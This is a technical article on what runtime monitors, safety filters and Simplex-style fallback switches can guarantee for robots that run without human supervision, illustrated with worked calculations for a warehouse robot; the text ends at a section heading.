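# Safety of robots deployed without human supervision: what runtime monitoring can and cannot guarantee

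## What a runtime monitor does and what a guarantee would require

A runtime monitor is software or hardware that observes a robot during operation and checks whether a stated condition still holds. The condition may be simple, such as "no person stands within two metres while the wheels turn", or hard to define, such as "the robot is still making progress with its task". When the condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm, changes or overrides the robot's next command, or stops the machine. Factories have used simple monitors for decades. Monitors matter more now because companies increasingly run robots with no person nearby to step in, and because neural networks choose more of the robots' movements.

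If a warehouse robot has both a runtime monitor and a red stop button, the site manager may wonder whether it can run overnight with no one on site. An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers, usually with a button, to end an actual or impending danger, so it doesn't help when no one is there. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that even with staff on site, a button protects little when the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. The manager must therefore look to the monitor, about which people often confuse three different claims: that it observes a fault, that it intervenes in time, and that no harm will occur.

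The example from here on is the manager's robot, a wheeled machine that carries bins along the aisles at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It starts braking 0.3 seconds after an event, such as a person stepping out from behind a rack, and that delay includes the monitor's own cycle. The brakes then slow the robot at 1.5 metres per second squared. These numbers are illustrative. Cleaners and guards may walk the aisles at night, so an unsupervised robot can still have people near it.

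### The loop and the monitor's place in it

A robot repeats a loop of sensing, deciding and acting many times a second. Laser scanners, cameras and wheel counters take measurements. A controller uses them to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then chooses a command, which the motors and brakes carry out. The movement changes what the sensors pick up next. In older robots, engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand. Newer ones may run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so engineers have no list of rules to read.

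The monitor runs alongside this loop and reads data from it at one or more points. It can check the measurements (whether the scanner's last reading is fresh), the command before it reaches the motors (whether a turn would take the robot into a closed aisle) or the motion that follows (whether the robot slowed down on command). In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe a tool that reads the messages passing between a robot's software modules and checks them against stated properties. At an automated manufacturing competition, they used monitors to check that a robot kept to its limits on speed and on distance from people.

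A monitor's verdict can lead to several responses. The mildest physical response comes from a safety filter, which changes a proposed command as little as possible to keep it within safe limits. A protective stop, which the robot's own safety system triggers, is more drastic. In a runtime assurance design, a trusted monitor can transfer control from an untrusted controller to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust. The monitor can also call for a handover, which transfers control or a decision to a person, either on site or remote. A robot that cannot continue its task should end up in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing still away from people.

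### Observing, intervening, guaranteeing

Observing a fault is the weakest of the three claims, and a monitor can still make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when nothing is going wrong, and a missed failure, which raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that nothing has failed. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which deals with runtime checks on AI systems in general, recommends that a monitor report whether a condition holds, fails, or has an unknown status because the evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner froze two seconds ago on a picture of an empty aisle. A monitor that can only report "holds" or "fails" might pass that picture as clear. If the monitor also checks the age of the data and can report "unknown", the robot can slow down.

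A monitor that intervenes must also do so in time. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists three breakdowns that can occur independently: the monitored condition misses the failure, the monitor detects the violation late, or no recovery is possible by the time it is detected. Fisher and colleagues illustrate the last two with a drone's battery. A monitor that checks only the current charge may raise the alarm when the drone can no longer fly home, so it has to predict how much charge the rest of the trip will use. More careful diagnosis takes time to compute, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that this delay may cause the collision the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

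A monitor must raise its alarm before the robot leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe. A later alarm may help explain an accident, but the fallback controller can no longer guarantee safety. *RESCUE* (2026) makes a related comparison for tasks, between the times at which monitors of vision-language-action models raise their alarms and the latest checkpoint at which an intervention still meets a recovery criterion. Without knowing when that checkpoint falls, it is hard to judge whether an alarm came early enough.

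A guarantee is a statement that a named property will hold, either always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions are true. A hundred successful interventions do not establish one. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* gives part of the reason: evidence that an assumption held at the instant of a check does not show that it held throughout the next action. If the assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, periodic checks cannot guarantee that the failure will be caught in time. A preventive guarantee based on checks requires enough time for the response to work, and either a limit on how much can change between checks or some other argument that covers the interval.

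A guarantee also requires a fallback that does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the monitor intervenes because the floor is slippery, hard braking is a poor fallback because it depends on grip. Shared parts cause a similar problem. If the controller and the monitor read the same scanner, one fault can affect both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and systems, notes that one shared failure can compromise several safeguards, and therefore calls for testing the safeguards together as well as individually.

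### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

A guarantee usually covers a safety property, which is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation is evident after a finite time. An example is "the robot never touches a person while moving." An absolute guarantee of this property would have roughly this form: if the scanner detects everyone within its range, nobody approaches faster than an assumed speed, the floor gives the assumed grip and braking starts within 0.3 seconds, then the robot never touches a person while moving. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of such contact in an hour of operation would stay below a stated figure, provided that guarantee's own assumptions hold.

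A little notation shows what the two have in common. Let *V* be the event that the robot violates the property during a stated period, *A* the event that all the assumptions hold throughout that period, and *δ* the promised upper limit on the probability of *V* when *A* holds. Then

P(*V*) ≤ *δ* + P(not *A*).

For an absolute guarantee, *δ* is zero, but the second term remains and includes all the risk that the proof left out. So in a leaky warehouse, a correct proof that assumes a dry floor may leave more risk than a modest statistical bound whose assumptions are reliable. Neither kind of guarantee covers harms outside the specified property, such as a bin sliding off the robot onto someone's foot.

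*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that formal proofs depend on how accurate their mathematical model is, and statistical claims on how the data were sampled. For example, a failure rate measured on summer nights in one building may not hold in winter in another. Industry grades the equipment that carries out safety functions on two standard scales, the safety integrity level (SIL) and the performance level (PL), according to how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

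Some monitors provide only statistical evidence. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for barrier certificates learned from data. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function meant to show that a robot will stay out of unsafe states. The monitor follows the robot's actual path and accumulates evidence against the certificate. In one experiment, a vision-language-action model opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack, and "unsafe" meant leaving a box-shaped workspace. Evaluating the certificate took 0.42 milliseconds per step, so speed was not much of an obstacle. An alarm means that the certificate may no longer apply. Engineers can choose to end the run early in response, but this leaves the task unfinished. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the certificate is correct, and a robot that stays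 inside the workspace could still hurt someone.

### Degrees of supervision

"Unsupervised" covers several arrangements, and the monitor has to do different things in each. A person beside the robot can see, hear and reach it. Reporters from Fortune (2024) watched an Amazon worker take over a malfunctioning warehouse robot with a joystick. A person who watches one robot continuously from a remote location can still notice things that no monitor checks, but only through cameras and a network connection. Fisher and colleagues describe accurate remote control as difficult, especially when the operator cannot see the surroundings directly.

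The larger change comes when one remote person is on call for many robots, because detection then moves from the human to the monitor, even though a human is still formally in charge. That person attends to a robot mainly when it signals for help, so nobody may ever learn of a failure the monitor misses. With nobody on call, the monitor and the fallback must also handle the failure without human help, and the robot has to remain safe in its minimal risk condition until somebody arrives. Fisher and colleagues asked in 2021 who would monitor and decide once there were millions of driverless vehicles. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human reactions are too slow to prevent many collisions, so a robot needs automatic protection even when a person is nearby.

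Robots in service in late 2026 span this range. Amazon has more than a million, but most move shelves and packages, and only a few thousand are arms that pick things up (Huxiu, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, 2026). In a trial of its Vulcan arm, 4,690 of 6,561 requests ended in a successful robotic pick, and people take over picks that fail (BTW Media). Starship Technologies reports over 3,000 pavement delivery robots and 10 million deliveries to date (*Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream*, 2026). The company says its robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision", which could still allow for staff on call. At Ohio State University, 125 robots from a competitor, Avride, made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year (Axios, *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus*, 2026). The robotaxi company Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans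 to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026), growth that will also require remote operators (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The humanoid maker AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year (Shanghai government, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5 in September for work near people without barriers. Its earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, so the company's 65,000 hours of operation (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026) are little evidence of how its robots perform without them.

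### Why testing leaves so much to the monitor

Tests before release can't settle the manager's question unless they cover everything the robot will meet. Engineers can sometimes get close to that with a hand-written controller that has a few simple inputs. A learned controller takes in whole camera images, of which there are far too many to test, and good behaviour on one image does not ensure good behaviour on another that a person would find similar. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that laboratory trials also commonly restrict the objects, the workspace, the length of the task and the ways people interact with the robot. Conditions then change in service as sensors drift, loads shift and software is updated. A lack of recorded harm after release is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reflect short exposure, cautious use or luck.

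Developers therefore limit what they claim. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it applies only to the places, people, objects, floors, light and loads that it covers. On an unattended site, the monitor has to detect when the robot leaves these operating conditions. Fisher and colleagues build monitors for this purpose from the assumptions of their pre-deployment proofs. A broken assumption removes the basis on which someone approved the robot, which is reason enough to restrict what it does next, although they stress that the robot is not necessarily unsafe.

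*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and a flood of alerts among the ways a runtime monitor can fail. For each monitored condition, it recommends that designers specify the assumption at stake, the signal and how often the monitor reads it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Much of this is ordinary engineering, but choosing the assumptions and constraints is harder because a monitor enforces only what someone has specified. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* gives the example of a rule about weapons, which helps only if the system recognises that a hammer can be one.

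## Stating what must never happen in a form a monitor can check

The site manager's first requirement is that the robot must not hurt anyone. No sensor measures harm, so engineers have to replace this requirement with conditions on things the robot can measure, such as distance and speed. Each condition leaves out part of the original requirement, and people easily forget this once the monitor is running.

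### From a hazard to a limit

In a risk assessment, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving mass of the warehouse robot. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard, for instance by standing in the robot's path. Harm is the injury that may follow. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes this chain from the machinery standard ISO 12100 and applies it to robots that receive commands in ordinary language. For each command, a language model checks the task, the surroundings and the user for hazards. It considers more than physical injury, and it also checks for actions that seem safe but have dangerous outcomes, such as leaving an object where someone will trip over it.

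The software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. A template can contain invariants, which must hold at every moment; guards, which must hold before a particular action starts; and abort conditions, which halt the robot at once. If no template fits, the software withholds permission and prompts a person to write one. In an empty building nobody will answer, so the job has to wait. A hazard that neither the model nor the engineers identified is a worse problem. Obi and colleagues call constraint checks "structurally blind" to such hazards.

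For the warehouse robot, "do not hurt anyone" first becomes "never strike a person while moving". That already leaves out the guard who trips over the parked robot, or who finds it blocking a fire door. Engineers then turn the new sentence into limits on distance, speed and force:

- A distance limit keeps a gap in which the robot can stop. It depends on a guess about how fast people move.
- A speed limit makes a collision milder and the stopping distance shorter, but a heavily loaded robot hits harder than an empty one at the same speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that one command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge it from the command alone.
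- A force limit matters when the other two have failed. The sensor registers force only once contact has begun, and a single figure can't distinguish a shin from a face.

The last step is to restate the limit in terms of a signal the monitor can read. A laser scanner measures the distance to surfaces, whether or not they belong to people. Racks are always close by in an aisle, so the monitor has to ignore objects on its map and measure the distance to the nearest object that isn't on it. It may then treat a person pressed against a rack as part of the rack. The requirement becomes "the nearest object not on the map is at least *d* metres away whenever the robot moves at speed *v*". A monitor can check this condition many times a second, but it is very different from "do not hurt anyone".

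### What a finite run can settle

A monitor only ever has a finite record of what the robot has done so far, and some requirements cannot fail on a finite record. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs, namely those that satisfy it. A property *P* is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning *u* that is beyond repair:

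*uw* is not in *P*, for every possible continuation *w*.

A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied however the run has gone so far. "Eventually deliver the bin" is a liveness property, since a robot that has not delivered the bin after nine hours might still deliver it in the tenth. "Never enter the closed aisle" is a safety property, since nothing the robot does after entering the aisle can undo the violation.

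Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "keep the bin locked until the robot reaches the packing station, and do reach it" requires that the bin never open before the robot arrives, which is the safety part, and that the robot arrive, which is the liveness part. A monitor can detect an early opening, but it can't determine from a finite record that the robot will never arrive.

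The monitors in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* account for this limit by reporting "true" if every continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The table applies these verdicts to four requirements for the warehouse robot. The last column shows whether stopping the robot would prevent the violation, which is a separate question.

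| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can halting the robot enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the closed aisle | Yes | No | Yes, if the robot halts in time |
| Eventually deliver this bin | No | Yes, on delivery | No |
| Deliver every bin eventually, in an endless stream of orders | No | No | No |
| Deliver this bin within ten minutes | Yes, after ten minutes | Yes, on delivery | No |

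A monitor can never reach a verdict on the third requirement. Pnueli and Zaks were the first to formalise the idea of a monitorable property, according to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010). A property is usually called monitorable if, after any finite record of events, some finite continuation would show it to be true or false. The third requirement fails this test because the stream of orders is endless, so no finite continuation can settle it. Engineers often write requirements like this. When Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas drawn from real specifications, 44 of the formulas were non-monitorable, and their monitors could only ever report "inconclusive".

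Even a monitorable property may be violated without an alarm, because the definition requires only that a verdict remain possible. Suppose a robot may patrol its route forever, but if it leaves the route for a detour, it must eventually reach a charging dock. The monitor reports "true" when the robot docks and "false" if it strays from both route and detour beforehand. If the robot circles on the detour forever, it violates the requirement, but the verdict stays "inconclusive". Safety properties don't have this gap, so engineers should rewrite open-ended requirements as safety properties where they can, usually by adding a deadline, as in the last row of the table.

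### What watching and halting can enforce

Detecting a violation does not prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked what a monitor can prevent if it watches a program step by step and terminates it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor must base its decision on the current run so far, without information about future steps or other runs. It can't allow a forbidden beginning because later steps might make the run acceptable, since the program might end before then. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so this type of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

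A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor can detect the breach exactly, but terminating the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. The same problem arises in the warehouse with the rule "never block a fire door for more than sixty seconds", since halting the robot in front of the door would cause the violation.

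Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A robot's monitor can only observe a person's footsteps. No monitor can enforce "the gap between robot and person never falls below one metre", because anyone can walk up to a parked robot. "The robot does not move while a person is within one metre" is a better requirement, because the monitor can control the robot's wheels.

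Some monitors edit actions instead of halting the program, as a safety filter does when it changes a command. Schneider argued that letting a program substitute an acceptable step would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Later theoretical work proved that monitors able to both suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until the series is complete, so that a payment and a delivery of data, for example, both happen or neither does. This technique suits software better than robots, because a monitor can't withhold the first half of a drive down an aisle until the second half has succeeded.

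Schneider's result also depends on assumptions that take work to satisfy. The monitor must receive a correct and complete account of the program's steps, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. The formal terms must cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. For a rule against sending messages, engineers have to find every route by which the program could send one. For "never enter the closed aisle", they have to count it as entry when only a bin overhanging the robot's front crosses into the aisle, or when the robot rolls in down a slope with its motors off.

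Under these assumptions, several monitors running together enforce all their policies, so engineers can build a complicated requirement from simple ones. This works because every monitor responds the same way, by terminating execution. But on a robot, one monitor may trigger a stop while another triggers a move away from the fire door, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

### Checking an earlier condition

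In Schneider's model, the monitor prevents a forbidden step by ending the program before the step happens. But a moving robot keeps rolling after its program ends. If the monitor for "never strike a person while moving" relied on a contact sensor, it would correctly detect a collision, but too late to prevent it. It has to check a condition that fails earlier, while the robot is still in the recoverable set. Schneider's analysis supports this approach, since enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any weaker policy that follows from it.

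The stricter condition here is a minimum gap. Let *v* be the robot's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *a* its deceleration, *h* the fastest speed at which a person might approach and *e* the error in the measured distance. The robot must begin its response while the gap is still at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *e*.

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops. At full speed, the warehouse robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop and covers 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. A person approaching at an assumed 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.1 metres in that time. With 0.1 metres for measurement error, *d* is about 3.4 metres. At 0.3 metres per second, just over one metre is enough, so a slower robot can work much closer to people.

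The distance *d* depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to move. For someone running at 3 metres per second, it rises to 5.2 metres. A person who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead breaches the condition as soon as the scanner detects them, which leaves too little room if they keep walking towards the robot. The robot therefore has to slow down before it reaches such corners.

A stricter condition also stops the robot when no harm was going to occur, for instance when a cleaner three metres away is walking away from it. Schneider points to the extreme case of a policy that forbids every run, which enforces any safety property but prevents the system from doing anything.

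### When the monitor cannot observe what matters

All of this assumes that the monitor knows the robot's present state. Runtime verification usually does assume this, as Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) note. They add to the monitor what engineers already know about the system, such as models from the design stage. For example, stopping distance depends on floor grip, which the robot has no sensor for. But if the wheel counters record more travel than the scanner does, the monitor can use a model of the robot to infer that the wheels are slipping. This inference may be wrong if the model is inaccurate, and it comes after the slipping has begun.

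If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical readings, a monitor that relies on those readings cannot distinguish them, whatever model it uses. For example, a scanner gets the same readings from an empty corner as from one with someone behind the rack. The engineer can add a sensor or make the robot act as if the situation is dangerous, for example by slowing down at every blind corner.

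When readings are missing or stale, the monitor should report "unknown" rather than "inconclusive". "Inconclusive" means that the verdict still depends on what happens next. A robot with a working scanner and a clear aisle normally gets "inconclusive" all night for the rule "never enter the closed aisle".

### What two proofs about monitors establish

A proof can settle whether a monitor's logic does what its designers intended. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for people and robots that share a workspace. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the same definitions it executes. The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and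 a maximum force.

Distance sets the initial risk level at safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed raises the level to at least warning, excessive force raises it to at least danger, and the emergency signal overrides everything. At "safe" the robot continues. At "warning" the monitor slows it, at "danger" it triggers a protective stop, and at "emergency" it triggers what Rashid calls an emergency stop. Rashid proves three theorems, each for every choice of thresholds and every set of readings:

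- The monitor's action is always one that the policy permits at the computed risk level.
- If the monitor lets the robot continue without restriction, the computed risk level is "safe".
- No permitted action is milder than the one the monitor chooses.

The three theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, which shows how little they depend on the world. Suppose the warning distance is one metre. The warehouse robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, so even under full braking it would hit a person standing in the aisle at nearly 0.8 metres per second, and all three theorems would still hold. They would also hold if the sensor readings were wrong. In one of Rashid's seven test scenarios, no human is present and the monitor lets the robot continue. If the sensors had missed someone, the monitor would have received the same input and let the robot continue.

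The proof therefore does not cover the thresholds, the sensors or the physical robot, or show that these four risk levels are the right ones. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or to live sensors. The monitor evaluates each set of readings separately, so it does not predict where a person is heading, and the theorems do not guarantee a maximum response time. The proof does rule out some ordinary programming mistakes, such as a branch of the code that lets the robot continue at full speed after a force violation.

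*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) shows how to monitor whether a patrol robot keeps returning to every part of a building. That requirement is a liveness property, so the paper replaces it with a safety property. Each part of the building has an uncertainty score that shrinks while the robot observes that part and grows while it doesn't, and no score may exceed a critical value. Before the patrol begins, a computer calculates an invariant set of positions, velocities and scores that the system should never leave as long as the assumed bounds hold. The monitor raises an alert when the system leaves this set, which should happen before any score reaches the critical value. It needs no access to the controller's workings.

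Calculating one set for the whole building soon becomes impractical. In an example with only two parts, the full calculation took 3,319 seconds, compared with 2.4 and 3.4 seconds for the separate parts. The main proposition, proved by hand, is that checking all the separate sets is equivalent to checking the full one. It assumes that each score changes independently of the others, and that all the calculations use the same workspace, velocity limits, observation areas and bounds on growth. Smoke drifting from room to room would violate the independence assumption.

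When Nenchev and Sotiriadis describe the monitor as free of false alarms and misses, they mean relative to the full set, which may itself match real failures poorly. Their definition of the set also has a problem, because it requires the system to stay in the set for every permitted velocity, including zero. A robot could stand still out of sight of some part while that part's score grew past any limit, so under a literal reading, no state with a score above zero would qualify. If the definition required only that some velocity keep the system in the set, the set would be useful but the equivalence could fail, because a robot may have time to reach either of two rooms but not both.

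The experiment supports the method better than the proposition does. A small robot patrolled a ten-part labyrinth, following a faulty plan that neglected two parts. The monitor raised alerts before the scores reached the critical value, with no false alarms, and each check took about 0.3 milliseconds. Three trials per configuration gave similar results. However, the monitor does not protect people, because the model leaves out moving obstacles. Noisy readings can also make the alert flicker on and off. Waiting for several violations in a row prevents this but delays the alert. An attacker who falsifies the position readings can hide a violation.

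### Writing the list of requirements

Before anyone builds a monitor, the manager can ask the supplier to put each requirement through the following steps.

1. Take a harm from the risk assessment and describe it as something the robot itself must never do. Note which harms the wording leaves out.
2. Ask what finite record would show a violation. If none would, add a deadline or a numerical limit.
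3. Name the signal, and decide what the monitor does when the signal is missing or old.
4. Work back from the harm to find how much distance or time the response needs. Add the measurement error, then set the threshold and the deadline.
5. Choose a response that the robot can still carry out once the condition has failed, and check that stopping doesn't cause the violation.
6. List every assumption behind the numbers. Give each one a monitor of its own or a reason to trust it.

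For the warehouse robot, three entries might look like this.

| Property | Signal | Threshold | Response | Deadline | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike a person while moving | Distance to the nearest object not on the map; wheel speed | 3.4 m at full speed, 1.1 m at 0.3 m/s | Protective stop | Braking starts within 0.3 s | The scanner detects everyone in range; nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s; the floor gives enough grip |
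| Never enter the closed aisle | Estimated position of the robot's outline, including its load | 1.3 m from the boundary at full speed | Protective stop | Braking starts within 0.3 s | The map is current; position error stays below 0.1 m; the floor gives enough grip |
| Never block a fire door for more than 60 s | Position; clock | 40 s in front of the door | Drive to a clear bay | Door clear by 60 s | The motors work; the way to the bay is free |

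The fire-door entry fails at the fifth step if the motors break, because the robot then cannot move clear of the door. The manager would have to keep someone within a minute of the robot or route it away from fire doors.

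## Overriding an untrusted controller before it is too late

A list of requirements defines when the robot has to respond, but engineers still need a dependable way to carry out the response, because the controller that chooses the robot's movements may be the part that has gone wrong. The usual solution is a runtime assurance design called the Simplex architecture. It offers the strongest guarantee a monitor can give, which is that the robot stays safe whatever the untrusted controller commands, as long as a short list of assumptions holds. The idea is more than twenty years old, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still choose it as the runtime layer for robots that use large neural networks.

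### How the Simplex architecture works

The untrusted controller does the robot's normal work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it. The fallback controller does much less, but predictably. On the warehouse robot, it brakes in a straight line and then keeps the wheels still. A monitor judges each command, and a switch passes one controller's command to the motors. Each cycle goes as follows:

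1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the robot to predict the state that this command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable set.
4. If it does, the switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch passes on the fallback controller's command instead.

The third step checks whether the robot can still avoid harm, which is stricter than checking whether it is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

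The monitor does not rely on the internal workings of the untrusted controller, so a company can retrain the controller's neural network without redoing the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the design, but they warn that a monitor does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller.

### The theorem and its proof

Let *R* be the recoverable set, *b*(*x*) the fallback controller's command in state *x*, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows when the robot is in state *x* and carries out command *u*. The theorem needs two facts about *R*:

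- Every state in *R* satisfies the safety property.
- If *x* is in *R*, then *F*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is also in *R*, so the fallback controller never takes the robot out of the set.

By the theorem, a robot that starts in *R* remains in *R* forever if the switch accepts a proposed command *u* only when *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R* and otherwise applies *b*(*x*).

The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. The robot starts in *R* by assumption. Suppose it is in *R* after some number of cycles. If the switch accepts the proposed command, the next state is in *R* because the monitor has just checked this. If the switch rejects it, the next state is in *R* because of the second fact. The robot is therefore in *R* after any number of cycles, and since every state in *R* is safe, the robot is always safe.

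The argument holds however the untrusted controller chose *u*. It depends on the fallback controller, though, so a robot with weaker brakes has a smaller recoverable set and needs a new calculation. It also requires checking the next state instead of the present one, since a single bad command could carry the robot from just inside *R* to well outside it. Engineers sometimes skip that prediction. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) skipped it for a motorised balancing pole in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a failure, but they acknowledge that the guarantee requires the prediction.

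### The warehouse robot and a fixed obstacle

Suppose someone has left a pallet in the aisle. At full speed, the robot needs 1.20 metres to stop, 0.45 before it brakes and 0.75 while it brakes, so the monitor must act while the pallet is at least that far away. (The earlier figure of 3.4 metres allowed for a person walking towards the robot.)

Now suppose a leak has wet the floor and halved the braking rate. The reaction distance is still 0.45 metres, but braking takes 1.50 metres, so the robot needs 1.95 metres to stop. A monitor set to 1.20 metres triggers as designed, and the robot still hits the pallet at almost 1.1 metres per second, about 70 percent of its full speed. The theorem remains true, but it applies only to a robot that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it no longer guarantees that this one will stop in time.

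The manager can either set the monitor for a wet floor at all times, so that it acts at 1.95 metres, or lower the robot's top speed to 1.1 metres per second whenever the floor may be wet. At that speed, the robot can stop within 1.14 metres even with half its braking, so the original threshold is long enough again.

### Adjusting a command with a safety filter

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or discards it. A safety filter can also choose something in between, such as braking gently. Many filters rely on a control barrier function *h*(*x*), a function of the robot's state that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. (It has nothing to do with the walking speed *h* used earlier.) The filter allows only commands that satisfy

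d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*(*x*),

where *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. Deep inside the set, *h* is large and the robot may approach the edge quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at the edge *h* may not fall any further. If *h* starts out positive, it therefore never becomes negative. Among the commands that meet this condition and that the motors can deliver, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed command *u*₀, by minimising (*u* − *u*₀)². When the command enters the robot's equations of motion linearly, this is a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

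For the robot and the pallet, let *u* be the acceleration, negative when braking, and let *g* be the gap that will remain when the command takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues work through a car approaching a wall, and their barrier function, adapted to this robot, is

*h* = *g* − *v*²/(2*a*),

the gap minus the braking distance. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Suppose the scanner measures 1.80 metres to the pallet and the untrusted controller proposes to keep going at 1.5 metres per second, so *u*₀ = 0. The delay uses up 0.45 metres, which leaves *g* = 1.35 and *h* = 1.35 − 0.75 = 0.60. With *α* = 1 per second, the condition becomes

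−1.5 − *u* ≥ −0.60, or *u* ≤ −0.90.

The permitted value closest to zero is −0.90, so the filter brakes at 0.90 metres per second squared, 60 percent of full braking, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle. On the wet floor, the true braking distance is 1.50 metres and the true value of *h* is −0.15, so the robot can no longer avoid the pallet, but the filter would still calculate *h* as 0.60.

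The value of *α* determines how early the filter intervenes. With *α* = 1, it starts to slow the robot 2.70 metres from the pallet. With *α* = 5, it starts at 1.50 metres and brakes harder.

Choosing *h* is more difficult. Some permitted command must exist in every state where *h* is not negative. In this example, full braking always qualifies because it makes the rate of change of *h* zero. If the engineers had used the gap alone as *h*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not depend on the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large enough set with a suitable *h* as the key challenge of the method.

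### Switching compared with filtering

Filtering interferes less with the robot's work. A robot with a filter can creep past the pallet, whereas one with a simple switch brakes hard, returns control to the untrusted controller, speeds up and brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid alternation wears out motors. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the same problem with filters. Near the edge of the set, small fluctuations in the measured state can turn the constraint on and off many times a second. They add that the optimisation may find no solution or not finish in time, and they chose Simplex partly for these reasons. Neither design prevents rapid switching by itself, and a filter also needs a fallback controller for the cycles in which the optimisation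 fails.

With a switch, engineers must also decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. The theorem allows this as soon as a proposed command passes the check. To prevent rapid alternation, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues kept the fallback controller in control for a minimum time in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). In their 2026 design, it keeps control until the robot has entered a smaller region well inside the recoverable set. A third option is to wait for a person to confirm, as Nesti and colleagues did after every safety stop of a small wheeled rover, but on a site unattended overnight, the robot would stay where it stopped until morning.

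A filter can correct a bad controller so smoothly that the robot appears to drive well. This is a particular problem when nobody is watching the robot. Unless the software records the difference between the proposed and actual commands, nobody will find out how much the filter is correcting.

### Calculating the recoverable set before or during operation

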